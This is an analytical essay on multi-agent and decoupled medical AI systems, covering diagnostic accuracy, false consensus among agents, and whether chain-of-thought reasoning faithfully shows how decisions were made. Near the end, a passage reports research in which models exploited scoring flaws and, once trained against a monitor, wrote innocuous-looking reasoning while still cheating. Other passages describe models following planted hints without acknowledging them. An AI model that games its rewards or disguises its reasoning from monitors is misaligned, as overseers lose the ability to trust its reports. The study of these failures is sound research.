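Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) led with a comparison in which the system was more than twice as accurate as physicians. We can learn little about the five roles from this comparison because much of the advantage came from the language model itself, as Antipov (2026) points out in *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов*. GPT-5 alone scored 42.8 points higher than the physicians, and the roles added another 4.3.

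The 4.3-point gain in accuracy is about 13 more correct diagnoses in 304 cases. If the two systems had been tested on separate samples of patients, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would be about −2 to 10.5 points. Both worked on the same cases, so comparing their results case by case could narrow that interval, but the gain is modest at best.

The effect on cost is much larger. With the tighter budget, MAI-DxO was about as accurate as GPT-5 alone and spent less than a sixth as much. But a single GPT-5 might also order fewer tests if its prompt included the prices and an instruction to economise, so a separate role for watching costs may not be necessary.

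The researchers illustrate the value of the roles with a patient who had repeated falls, weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone ordered a series of tests for nerve disorders and settled on a vague combination of causes. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with an earlier stomach bypass and a diet low in fruit, tested the patient's vitamin C level and found scurvy. The researchers reviewed some of the cases and found that a model working alone sometimes stayed with its first hypothesis. The example shows how an agent that challenges a diagnosis could help, but one chosen case doesn't show how often such challenges turn a right answer into a wrong one.

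Antipov reports that all 15 authors work for Microsoft and own shares in it, and nobody has yet replicated the results independently. Every patient in the difficult set had a disease to find, but most people who write to a clinic about a fever don't have anything rare, so the test doesn't show how many of them MAI-DxO would send for unnecessary scans. Microsoft plans to try the system on real patients at a Boston hospital, alongside their usual care.

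### What a single agent keeps

Dividing the work can also take useful information away from the agent that needs it. *Decoupling Reasoning from Action* (Sompalle, 2026), a workshop paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference, compared three agent designs on general rather than medical tasks, all using GPT-4o. In the first, a single agent planned, called the tools and stored its memory. The second split planning from tool calls but let both agents share a memory. The third also moved the memory into a separate component that the others consulted only when needed. Sompalle tested each design at six levels of distraction, adding between 6 and 25 irrelevant items, for a total of 18 runs of 15 tasks each.

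All three arrangements completed every task. When there were few distractions, the single agent scored higher than the fully divided arrangement on all five measures of quality. On a scale from 0 to 10, the single agent scored 8.08 and the divided arrangement 7.12 for giving the tools the right inputs, and they scored 7.80 and 6.94 for choosing suitable tools. The other three differences were under 0.3 points, which is too small to mean much with 15 tasks. Sompalle suggests that the single agent benefits from seeing the full record of its own tool calls, because the record works like a chain of thought. The arrangement with a shared memory did not score highest on any of the five measures.

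Sompalle's conclusion that separation wins when there are many distractions is about how running time grows. From the lowest to the highest level of distraction, the single agent's time rose from 71 to 231 seconds and the fully divided agent's from 189 to 260. The divided agent slowed down far less, but it was slower at every level. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may cope better with a cluttered record.

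### What happens when the agents confer

Many medical multi-agent systems imitate a case conference. Several agents, with roles such as radiologist or surgeon, each give an opinion and review the others'. A coordinating agent then synthesizes them, and the discussion may continue for more rounds. Most evaluations score only the final answer. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined the discussions themselves.

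They collected 3,600 logs from six such systems, which had answered questions from six medical datasets, three with only text and three that include images such as scans or tissue slides. They read 720 of the logs closely and listed ten recurrent failures. Two clinical experts then independently labelled another 360 logs. The experts found no failure that the list didn't cover, and their agreement was fairly good, with a kappa of 0.76 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

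The group then built an AI agent that checks for each failure at fixed points in the discussion without interfering. It audited 14,400 cases, 100 for each combination of system, dataset and underlying model.

| Failure | Share of audited cases (%) |
|---|---|
| **Understanding the case** | |
| Stating an observation that the case doesn't support | 16.6 |
| Answering without using the required input, such as an image | 4.6 |
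| **Discussion** | |
| Assigning roles that don't suit the question | 22.7 |
| Not using the specialist knowledge that a role calls for | 42.7 |
| Repeating initial views instead of re-examining the evidence | 98.4 |
| Leaving conflicting claims unresolved | 9.3 |
| **Synthesis and decision** | |
| Dropping a correct minority view for an incorrect majority | 5.1 |
| Accepting a view because of the agent's role | 28.8 |
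| Ignoring contradictions between the agents' reasons | 5.5 |
| Changing the answer between rounds on the same findings | 18.5 |

The figure for unsuitable roles covers only systems that choose roles for each case, and the last figure covers only cases with decisions in more than one round.

One tissue-slide case shows how an error can spread. The first agent chose the correct answer but mistook the label on the specimen for a surgical clamp and described the scene as an operation. Later agents built on that description without going back to the image, and in the end all the agents agreed on the wrong answer. In another case, the system assembled radiologist, internist and surgeon agents to interpret a slide of cervical tissue, but no pathologist agent.

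Agents could also agree on an answer while disagreeing about the reasons. In a question about cancer, three agents chose the same option but used incompatible rules for how affected lymph nodes determine the stage. The coordinating agent described this as a difference in terminology. When the agents disagreed about a pelvic scan, the coordinator followed the one with the title of radiologist, although two other specialists held to a different answer. A radiologist's view of a scan may well deserve more weight, so Zhu and colleagues counted this as a failure only when the coordinator relied on the title instead of checking the image or text.

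Some reviews added what a second opinion should, though the auditor rarely found this. In a question about emergency breathing tubes, for example, one reviewer pointed out that 30 attempts might be too few to dismiss two misplaced tubes, and asked whether the study had considered speed as well as success.

Deference to roles affected 35 per cent of first-round syntheses and 69 per cent of third-round ones. Ignored contradictions rose more steeply, from 3 to 70 per cent. These increases don't prove that longer discussions make agents less careful, because a system that stops as soon as its agents agree sends only the disputed cases to a third round, and those were harder from the start.

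### How far to trust the counts

The auditor can make mistakes, so the group checked it against human judgment. For each type of failure, they drew 20 instances that the auditor had flagged and 20 that it hadn't, 400 in all, and three medical experts judged each one. By majority vote, the experts rejected 48 of the 200 flags, nearly a quarter, and found a failure in only six of the 200 unflagged instances. The auditor therefore misses little but raises many false alarms. The experts also often disagreed with each other (kappa 0.63).

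The auditor's accuracy varied with the type of failure. It was nearly perfect at recognising unsuitable roles, which it can check against the question. For unused specialist knowledge, the published score implies that the experts upheld only 12 of the 20 flags and found no missed cases. If the same share of flags were right throughout, the true rate would be about 26 per cent, not 43. The rate of unsupported observations may be closer to the truth, because the score implies that 13 of 20 flags were right and that the auditor missed two failures among the 20 unflagged instances. At those rates, false alarms and misses would roughly cancel out across all instances. Samples of 20 are too small to correct the table's figures with confidence.

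The 98.4 per cent figure is the share of cases in which any agent repeats its view at least once, so a long discussion has more chances to qualify. The rate per individual check is still 87 per cent. Repetition does no harm when the first view was right, but it does mean that the agents' later agreement adds little evidence.

The 5.1 per cent figure for suppressed minority views may understate a serious weakness, because it divides by all cases, including those in which the agents agreed from the start and there was no correct minority to suppress. In the second and third rounds, the rate at each step was between 17 and 19 per cent.

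Suppose three agents discuss our patient. Two suggest influenza, and the third suggests an embolism because of the knee operation. The coordinator writes that the team agrees on a viral illness. An auditor can find the dissenting opinion in the log and count how often the system loses such opinions. A single model leaves no separate opinions to compare, so nobody could measure this failure in it. A developer can also change the step where the dissent disappeared, for example by requiring the coordinator to report every minority diagnosis that could be fatal. In this respect, the failures in the table are evidence that dividing the work makes a system easier to audit.

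A clinician who reads only the summary is in a worse position, because three specialist agents that agree look like three opinions when they may be the same model repeating one opinion under three titles. The clinician might reasonably be more sceptical of the same answer from a single model. Zhu and colleagues recommend treating even a unanimous recommendation as a preliminary hypothesis, and showing clinicians the votes, the dissenting reasons and the unresolved contradictions.

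I find the second reading more important for reliability, because the usual argument for such systems is that the agents check each other.

The audit found little such checking. It compared the agents' statements only with the case and with each other, so it can't show whether the stated reasons produced the answers.

### Does the benefit shrink as models improve?

Zhu and colleagues also used 2,400 cases to compare the six systems with the same language models working alone. Collaboration raised accuracy in some of the 24 combinations of dataset and model but lowered it in many others, typically where the single model was already strong.

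Arithmetic can explain this pattern. Suppose a discussion corrects 30 per cent of a model's wrong answers and spoils 5 per cent of its right ones. A model that starts at 60 per cent accuracy gains 12 points and loses 3, so it ends at 69. A model that starts at 90 per cent gains 3 points and loses 4.5, so it ends at 88.5. With these invented rates, discussion lowers accuracy once the model is right more than about 86 per cent of the time. A more accurate model therefore needs reviewers that spoil fewer right answers, and adding more reviewers is not enough.

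Other results support the same conclusion. Gemini 3 Pro, which came out after the CURE-Bench competition, scored 81.3 with web search. That matched CureAgent with 30 executors and three analysts but no search, and was only 2.5 points below the same system with search. In the AMIE ablation, too, a newer model with a simple prompt outscored the older model with a second agent. But these results don't show that the older systems' designs have become useless, because the newer models might benefit from them too. Xie and Zhang expected much better results from CureAgent with Gemini 3 Pro, but the model came out too late for them to build the system around it.

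The size of the benefit also depends on whether it is measured in points or as a share of errors removed. MAI-DxO's roles gained 4.3 points over GPT-5 alone, removing about a fifth of its 21.1 points of error. One executor and one analyst removed a similar share of TxAgent's errors (5.4 of 30.7 points). The tasks and systems differ, so these results don't establish a trend, but gains in points can shrink partly because there are fewer errors left to remove.

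Dividing the work is more likely to remain useful when the agents have different abilities, not just different assigned roles. In *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) combined a general language model with smaller models trained to interpret electrocardiograms and heart ultrasound. They tested the system, HetMedAgent, on three decisions about heart patients, without a clinician's help. For admission risk, it reached an AUROC of 0.866, against 0.823 for the best of four other multi-agent systems with the same inputs. (AUROC is the chance that a system ranks a random patient who has the outcome above one who doesn't, and guessing gives 0.5.) It also led in identifying the cause of the disease, by 0.801 to 0.751, and its severity, by 0.727 to 0.692. Wang and colleagues report that the combination did significantly better than either kind of model alone. This advantage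 would disappear if a general model learned to read the raw heart signals as well as the specialist models do.

Privacy is another reason to divide the work. A hospital may be unable to send patient records to an outside company, while the models it can run itself are weaker. In *CARE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 supplies categories of risk and rules for moving between them without receiving any patient's measurements, and a local model applies them to the record. The researchers tested whether the system could predict organ decline within 12 hours, using 1,000 moments in intensive care when the patient seemed calm and free of pain but had dangerously low blood pressure. Single models and other agent systems leaned heavily towards one answer, whereas CARE was more balanced and did best overall. Half of the test cases did get worse, compared with about 9 per cent of the eligible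 records, so a ward could expect a much higher proportion of false alarms than the test produced.

HetMedAgent also uses disagreement as a reason to call a clinician. It averages three signs of uncertainty: low confidence among the specialist models, conflict between their findings, and incoherence in the final reasoning. If the average exceeds a threshold, a clinician reviews the case. This is a sensible response to false consensus, but two of the signs are weak. The coherence measure is based on how similar each step of the reasoning is to the next, so a smooth argument from a false premise would pass. The confidence measure uses only the most confident specialist. If our patient's electrocardiogram is clearly normal, as it can be with an embolism, that finding would make the whole case look safer, even if the model reading the ultrasound was unsure.

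## Does the written reasoning show how the decision was made?

The third link in the case for separation holds only if the plan accurately describes how the system reached its decision. When a language model writes the plan, as in AMIE, the stated reasons may have led to the decision, or the model may have made the same decision without them and written reasons to fit it.

### What a faithful explanation requires

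*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) sets four conditions for written reasoning to count as a faithful explanation. Suppose a planner writes that pain on breathing in after a knee operation suggests a clot, so the patient should go to hospital.

- Causal relevance: each stated reason makes a difference. If the planner would have chosen hospital without the operation, the operation doesn't belong in the explanation.
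- Causal dependence: the conclusion comes from the stated reasoning. This fails if the word "emergency" in the patient's message settled the matter and the planner then wrote a medical argument for it.
- Completeness: the explanation includes every factor that was critical to the decision. This fails if the patient's age tipped the balance and the plan leaves it out.
- Soundness: the reasoning follows proper standards, such as those of logic.

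Barez and colleagues call the four conditions jointly necessary, but they also say that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can reason badly. If a planner puts embolism last because it wrongly assumes that clots always cause a cough, and writes this down, the plan is still a faithful account of how the bad decision was made, which is what an auditor would want.

A model's description of its own method can be wrong even for simple arithmetic. Barez and colleagues recount how Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined memorised patterns for numbers of about that size with a separate calculation. When the researchers asked how it had found the sum, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. A written explanation usually covers only one of the many routes a language model computes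 along at once, and that route may not be the one that mattered to the answer.

Many medical researchers nevertheless rely on written reasoning. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025. In 217 of them, a method or safety claim depended on the reasoning accurately describing the model's computation. The share was higher among the medical papers (14 of 35), which the group also checked by hand. The count excludes claims that a system is transparent because of its architecture, so it doesn't cover the main argument for decoupled designs.

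Later tests followed the approaches of two studies from 2023. Turpin and colleagues biased the prompt, for example by always putting the correct answer to the sample questions in the same position. Such biases reduced the models' accuracy by as much as 36 per cent, and the models' explanations never mentioned the position. Lanham and colleagues cut the models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and the final answers often stayed the same.

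### Removing clues from exam questions

Few researchers have run such tests on medical reasoning. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, call faithfulness the least developed part of the field. They found only one clinical study that removed stated reasons to see whether the answer changed, though their search was not exhaustive. At least two more such studies appeared in August and September 2026.

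*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and supported each one with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only 10 to 12 per cent of these removals changed the answer.

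Accuracy fell for all three models after the removals, from 92 to 90 per cent for ChatGPT-5, from 86 to 78 for Claude and from 89 to 84 for Gemini, so on balance the quoted clues were helping. The group nevertheless concludes that the removals improved answers more often than they spoiled them, and takes this as a sign that the stated steps were not the real ones. For ChatGPT-5, the removals fixed 31 per cent of the incorrect answers and spoiled 5 per cent of the correct ones, but there were only eight incorrect answers and 92 correct ones, so they fixed two or three answers and spoiled nearly five.

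In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) put 150 questions from the same collection to six models, two of them specialised in medicine. Each model gave an answer and listed the clinical concepts behind it. The researchers then removed each concept from the question in turn, and counted it as causally necessary if the answer changed. Only 23.3 per cent of the concepts were necessary by this test, ranging from 13 per cent for MiniMax-M2.5 to 33 per cent for a version of DeepSeek-R1. The share of necessary concepts was 21 per cent when the original answer was correct and 40 per cent when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that the models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then justify them with plausible clinical language.

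### The newborn with a heart defect

A worked example from the same study shows how much these percentages depend on the method. GPT-4o-mini received the case of a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving her heart. Her mother had been exposed to lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. Asked which further finding was most likely, the model chose a low level of parathyroid hormone. That fits DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition that can affect the face, the heart and the parathyroid glands. The model cited five concepts:

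| Concept cited | Answer after removal | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Malformations present at birth | Same | Not used |
| Heart defect | Different | Causal |
| Mother's substance use | Same | Not used |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Different | Causal |
| Underactive parathyroid glands | Different | Causal |

Three of the five concepts count as causal, so the explanation scores 0.60. The verdict on the heart defect makes sense, because deleting the abnormal vessel removes a specific clue. The last two verdicts are puzzling, because DiGeorge syndrome and underactive parathyroid glands are the model's own conclusions, and neither appears in the case as Bolla and colleagues print it. The nearest match is the answer option about parathyroid hormone, which the model had chosen. If the researchers deleted that option, the model had to choose another. If they deleted nothing, the answer changed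 for some other reason. Either way, the result doesn't show that the model's reasoning about DiGeorge syndrome led to its answer.

The answer may have changed by chance. In a separate test, the group rephrased this case three times without changing the medical content, and GPT-4o-mini answered one of the three versions differently.

Chance may affect the overall result as well. When Bolla and colleagues put each question to the models ten times without removing anything, on average about 12 per cent of the replies differed from the model's usual answer. They don't subtract this variation from their 23.3 per cent. The variation could also explain why wrong answers seemed more faithful, because an uncertain answer is more likely to be wrong and also more likely to change after any edit. In line with this, the models' most consistent answers had the lowest share of causal concepts. *Reasoning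 in Two Dimensions* (2026) reports the opposite, that less faithful answers were more uncertain, but it uses a different measure, which checks whether an answer depends on steps that shouldn't support it.

### A faithful program can fail the same test

Removing a clue has little effect if the question repeats it. In a sample prompt from Afolabi and colleagues' paper, a baby has recurrent bacterial infections. The researchers black out that phrase, but the next sentence still says that the baby had been in hospital several times "due to his bacterial infections". A model that had actually relied on this clue could still use it.

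The remaining clues can also be enough to support the same diagnosis when one is removed. A program that calculates probabilities as MoBayes does has a trace that is faithful by construction. With the figures from the running example, it gives embolism a probability of 0.95 if the patient has pain on breathing in, no cough and a recent operation. Leaving out one finding at a time lowers this to 0.84 (pain), 0.73 (cough) or 0.70 (operation). Embolism remains the leading diagnosis each time, so the test would count all three findings as unused and give the trace a score of zero, although the program included every one of them in its multiplication.

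A careful doctor might not score much better. For *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), two clinicians reviewed 197 exam questions after edits such as reversing the severity of a symptom or changing the patient's age, and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5 per cent of them.

The low percentages therefore show that a list of five reasons is a poor guide to which ones the decision depends on, though they don't show that the stated reasons were false. If a nurse discovers that the knee operation was ten years ago, she can't tell from the plan alone whether the advice still applies.

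### Editing the reasoning instead of the question

Xu and colleagues also edited the reasoning. They tested 14 models on four collections of medical questions, producing about 364,000 answers. In some tests they deleted steps, changed their order or replaced a decisive word, and then had the model continue from the altered text. Accuracy barely changed, and the models also did no worse when the researchers didn't ask them to reason in writing. For these questions, the models evidently didn't need the written reasoning. But they still had the question, so they could have ignored the altered text and solved the problem again.

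The group's main measure covers edits to the question that change a clinically meaningful detail. In 73 per cent of cases, the new reasoning didn't mention the changed detail and the answer stayed the same. When the researchers changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", for example, Llama-3.1-8B went on reasoning about the acute kind. A clinician could spot this clear failure by comparing the reasoning with the question. However, the measure also includes cases in which a model ignores an unimportant change of age and doesn't mention it, and reasoning that leaves out a detail the model ignored is faithful. The 73 per cent figure therefore probably overestimates how often the reasoning was unfaithful. Most of the models were also small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and for GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 the researchers could study only the answers.

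Editing a model's reasoning to see whether its answer changes can also make the model look more faithful than it is. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), a paper on medical models that interpret images, warns that earlier tests of this kind don't control for deference. A model may adopt corrupted reasoning just because the text is in front of it, as it might adopt a user's suggestion. If so, a changed answer doesn't show that the model's own reasoning normally determines its answers.

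### Does the model admit to taking a hint?

Hint tests avoid the problem of redundant clues because the researcher supplies the cause. If a model switches to an answer after someone suggests it, the suggestion very probably caused the switch, and the researcher can check whether the explanation mentions the suggestion.

Afolabi and colleagues added a hint to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. ChatGPT-5 chose that option for 74 of the 100 questions, Claude for 80 and Gemini for 85. Claude acknowledged the hint in 51 of its explanations, while ChatGPT-5 and Gemini never did. Claude chose the wrong option about 80 per cent of the time whether or not it acknowledged the hint. The researchers detected acknowledgements by searching for set phrases, so they may have missed some. They also presented the hint as a fact and allowed only two to four sentences of reasoning,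 which may have encouraged the models to follow the hint without acknowledging it.

Patients and referral letters often contain hints too, such as "it's probably just flu".

At least one weakness from 2023 has not persisted. Afolabi and colleagues also ran a version of Turpin's position test, using three sample questions whose correct answer was always B. The models wrongly chose B for only 1 or 2 per cent of the test questions.

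The results of hint tests also vary greatly with the method. According to Barez and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39 per cent of the time in one 2025 study and 59 per cent in another. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports 74.8 per cent and attributes the difference from the 39 per cent result to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Even at the highest rate, about a quarter of the explanations don't mention the hint that influenced the answer.

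Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint makes an explanation incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful, because any short account of a complicated computation has to omit something. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models on general-knowledge questions, where at least 80 per cent of the explanations failed the hint test. They then applied other tests to the explanations that had failed, including one that replaced the whole explanation with three dots to see whether the answer changed. In many settings it changed more than 20 per cent of the time, which suggests that those explanations had contributed to the answer.

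Their most informative experiment tested whether a hint affects a model's answer only directly or also through the written reasoning. The researchers took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint and attached it to the original question without the hint. This reasoning made the hinted answer more probable, even though it never mentioned the hint, which shows that the hint had affected the answer at least partly through the reasoning.

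This is good evidence that written reasoning contributes to the decision, but it is less reassuring for someone who has to check a plan. Suppose the word "flu" leads the planner to emphasize the fever and play down the pain, and this one-sided analysis leads to a diagnosis of influenza. The analysis contributed to the decision, but a reviewer reading it would not learn that the word "flu" had biased it. Barez and colleagues count such an omission as a failure of completeness, so part of the disagreement is about what "faithful" should mean.

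Zaman and Srivastava also found that models are more likely to mention a hint at least once when they get more attempts. With one model and one type of hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the hint was close to 90 per cent. If each explanation had the same independent chance of mentioning it, a chance of only 13 per cent would be enough to produce that result (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), and a clinician normally reads only one plan. For two less conspicuous types of hint, extra attempts made little difference with the small models.

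### Written reasoning as a warning signal

An incomplete explanation can still be useful for monitoring, where a person or program scans the reasoning for signs of trouble, as long as it reveals problems reasonably often. Barez and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of chain of thought, recommend that developers keep using it for this purpose. They cite research by Baker and colleagues in which the written reasoning showed that models were exploiting flaws in how their tasks were scored.

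A clinic could scan plans in the same way. If the planner writes that the patient has already identified the illness as flu and that questions about clots are unnecessary, the system can call a clinician before sending the reply. But the absence of such a sentence is only weak evidence that the patient's self-diagnosis didn't influence the planner.

Developers can also make a model's written reasoning unreliable by training on it. Baker and colleagues found that when they rewarded a model for reasoning that passed a monitor, it learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing to cheat. A company that trains its planner to produce plans clinicians like might run a similar risk.

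The case for monitoring written reasoning is stronger for difficult tasks. A model can often answer an exam question without writing anything down, but it may need written steps as part of its computation when it has to work through several guidelines and coordinate a dozen treatments. Bolla and colleagues found tentative evidence for this. For MiniMax-M2.5, the share of causal concepts rose from under 4 per cent on easy questions to 38 per cent on the 23 hardest, although greater uncertainty could also explain the increase. Tests based on exam questions may therefore underestimate the importance of written reasoning in complex cases.

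### Answering parts of the question separately

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that bears most directly on separation, though it is not medical. A model split each question into simpler ones. It answered each subquestion in a separate call, without seeing the original question or the other subquestions, though a subquestion could quote an earlier answer. In a final call, it received the original question with all the answers and chose an option. For comparison, the model also wrote subquestions and answers in a single call and, separately, an ordinary chain of thought. The experiment used one model, related to Claude 1.3, and 1,200 questions.

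| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one call | Subquestions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers that changed when the reasoning contained an added mistake (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

The middle column distinguishes the effect of the format from that of separate calls. Most of the increased sensitivity to mistakes came from writing the reasoning as subquestions, and using separate calls added only about 5 points. With the wrong suggestion, the format alone made things worse, while separate calls cut the loss to less than a third. We would expect this if separation works by keeping the suggestion away from the intermediate steps. Some influence remained because the model still saw the original question when splitting it up and when giving its final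 answer.

For our patient, one call could list the dangerous causes of pain on breathing in without being given the word "flu". But the same isolation could also leave the knee operation out of a call that needs it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that the model sometimes wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without more context, which may partly explain why accuracy fell. If an answer depends more on the written steps, a mistake in those steps is also more likely to reach the patient.

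In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) point out that each separate call can still have hidden influences. Their method changes the answer to fit the explanation. The model first answers and explains. A second model then deletes every fact that the explanation didn't credit, and the first model answers the shortened question from scratch. The researchers measured the correlation between each fact's effect on the answer and how often the explanations credited it, where 1 is perfect. On questions where a hint had previously changed the answer, the correlation for a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, rose from 0.27 to 0.87. Telling the model to ignore the user's opinion raised it to only 0.48.

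This method works well when the hidden influence should not count, such as a job applicant's gender. In medicine, the fact missing from the explanation may be the most important one. Suppose the planner favours hospital because of the knee operation, but its explanation mentions only the pain. The method would delete the operation from the input and ask again. The new explanation might be more complete, but the advice might change to staying at home because the operation was left out.

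### What separation can enforce

A developer can make the reply depend on the plan by giving the language module only the plan. The models that Xu and colleagues tested could recover from corrupted reasoning because they still had the question. A language module that receives only the instruction "ask about recent surgery" can't work out a different decision, because it hasn't seen the conversation. AMIE doesn't have this safeguard, because its dialogue agent sees everything the patient writes.

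Even this restriction ties the reply only to the plan's instructions, not to the reasons given for them. If the plan recommends hospital because of the patient's knee operation, a developer could change the stated reason to a family history of clots and the patient might receive the same message. To show how the decision was made, the reasons must accurately describe the earlier step in which the planner read the conversation and chose hospital. The planner is a language model explaining its own output, so all the problems described above apply. Adding another model to plan for the planner would only move those problems to the new model.

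Separation does make the planner easier to test. A developer can run the same case with and without the sentence "it's probably just flu" and compare how often embolism drops down the list of diagnoses. Each version needs many runs because single results vary by chance. If the sentence changes the ranking and the plans never mention it, the developer has found a hidden influence. This works only for influences that someone thinks to test. The clinical studies described here also tried it only on single models answering exam questions, not on decoupled designs.

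Strict separation avoids the problem for the decision itself, but a language model still interprets the patient's less definite answers. Suppose the patient says breathing in hurts "a bit". Suppose also that the earlier mention of flu leads the model to label this answer "uncertain" instead of a clear yes. In the running example, that label alone would put influenza ahead of pneumonia. The trace would faithfully record the label and every calculation after it, but not that the mention of flu had affected the label.

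## Do errors slip in between the patient's words, the plan and the reply?

A decoupled design can go wrong at three steps: turning the patient's words into data, the data into a plan, and the plan into a reply. A truthful plan doesn't help the patient if the planner worked from the wrong facts or if the reply departs from the plan.

Suppose our patient mentions the fever, the pain, last month's knee operation and a calf that has ached since a long flight. Three different errors could each leave the patient at home. The language module might record only the fever and the pain. The planner might finish its plan before the patient mentions the calf. Or the reply might say that a check-up would be sensible when the plan is to send the patient to hospital now.

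### From the patient's words to data

Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, measured how much a patient's way of talking affects a model's answers. They took 1,000 cases from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, and had a language model retell each one as a clinician, as a patient worried about money and work, and as a patient who spoke in terms of family, tradition and metaphor. An automatic check confirmed that every retelling kept the original facts, and three physicians found nothing missing in a sample of 100 cases.

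Twelve open models, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, then answered the questions. Their average accuracy was 63.5 per cent when the questions were in the clinician's voice, 54.6 per cent in the worried patient's and 53.1 per cent in the more metaphorical patient's. In one case, a man with a form of dementia says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". In the clinician's version, he denies hallucinations. Eight of 11 models chose the right diagnosis from the clinician's version, but when they read the patient's words, eight of 11 wrongly chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes hallucinations.

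The way of talking may not explain the whole difference. The patients' versions were more than twice as long, and the model wrote them at a setting that allows more random variation. Length and added medical details didn't account for the difference, but that setting may have contributed to it. Real patients may also talk differently from a language model's imitation of them.

The group also tested whether a handover helps. In some runs, the model first converted the patient's account into a structured form, with fields such as symptoms, medications and history, and then answered from the form alone. In others, it first rewrote the account as a clinical case description. These are averages for the 11 models that could do both:

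| Correct answers (%) | Clinician's voice | Patients' voices | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account, answered directly | 64.5 | 54.7 | 57.9 |
| Account, with step-by-step reasoning | 67.6 | 58.6 | 61.6 |
| Structured form only | 56.4 | 51.5 | 53.1 |
| Account and structured form together | 62.6 | 56.1 | 58.3 |
| Rewritten account only | 63.3 | 58.6 | 60.2 |

Extracting the facts into a form made the answers less accurate. It halved the accuracy gap between the clinician's voice and the patients' voices, but only because accuracy fell more with the clinician's voice. Adding a reasoning agent and medical calculators to the form lowered overall accuracy to 50.8 per cent. Rewriting the account also halved the gap, and it improved accuracy with the patients' voices. But reasoning step by step from the original account, without a handover, was just as accurate with those voices and more accurate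 overall.

The form did badly mainly because it lost information. Another language model compared the texts and estimated that the form kept 72 to 73 per cent of the facts in the patients' accounts, while the rewritten version kept 81 to 84 per cent. The form mostly lost context, such as symptoms the patient didn't have and details of exposures. It would probably keep the pain but might lose the long flight, because it had no field for exposures. A better form would lose less, so the result doesn't count against structured data in general.

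Rewriting also adds facts. About a third of the rewritten patient accounts stated an age in years that the patient hadn't given, and the typical error was eight years. Between 19 and 29 per cent, depending on the voice, contained a measurement or a drug dose that wasn't in the original. The models added stock phrases such as "no known drug allergies". For our patient, an invented "no recent travel" could be worse than a missing fact, because the planner would treat the question as answered.

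MedDEx, the cancer system in which structured fields greatly improved agreement with clinicians, passes those fields to a program that can't interpret a patient's story. The models in this study could read the story directly, so the form mostly removed information, which would explain why the two results seem to conflict. Strict separation therefore requires structured input, but such input is harder to justify when a language model makes the decision.

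A missed emergency can also end the process before anyone plans anything. *CLARITY* (2025) describes a clinical assistant that its developers piloted on more than 55,000 dialogues. Its emergency detector missed about half of the emergencies (a recall of 49 per cent) and raised false alarms in only 2 per cent of non-emergencies. Catching more emergencies would normally mean accepting more false alarms.

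### From data to plan

Even complete data can arrive too late. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of AMIE for video calls. It has a Talker and a Planner like those of AI co-clinician, plus a Perception Agent that records observations from the video and audio. The Planner starts a new round of reasoning at most once every 10 seconds. The Talker replies using the latest finished plan instead of waiting for a new one.

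Letting the Talker reply without waiting for an updated plan cut the average delay before a reply from 21.4 seconds, in the earlier AI co-clinician design, to 2.6 seconds. But as in the text version of AMIE, a reply can be based on a plan made before the patient's latest message, such as the one about the aching calf.

The designers reduce this risk by giving the Planner broad goals that change only occasionally, and by instructing the Talker to handle any mismatch between the plan and the conversation. The second measure makes the system harder to audit, because a Talker allowed to depart from an outdated plan may also depart from a current one, and then the plan no longer determines the reply.

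The system still did much better with delayed plans than with none. In 20 simulated consultations, a language model grader gave the full system 87 per cent of the checklist points and the Talker alone 71 per cent. In a larger study with patient actors and 100 scenarios, clinicians gave the system 83 per cent and physicians on video calls 68 per cent.

A plan can also be out of date even when the planner has all the new information. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) reports that language models tend to keep an interpretation after the user has contradicted it. A planner that had settled on influenza might add the knee operation to its notes and leave the diagnosis unchanged. The paper proposes that the system delay committing to an interpretation, explicitly strike out contradicted hypotheses and then rebuild its answer from the corrected record. It presents this as a design principle,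 not a complete solution.

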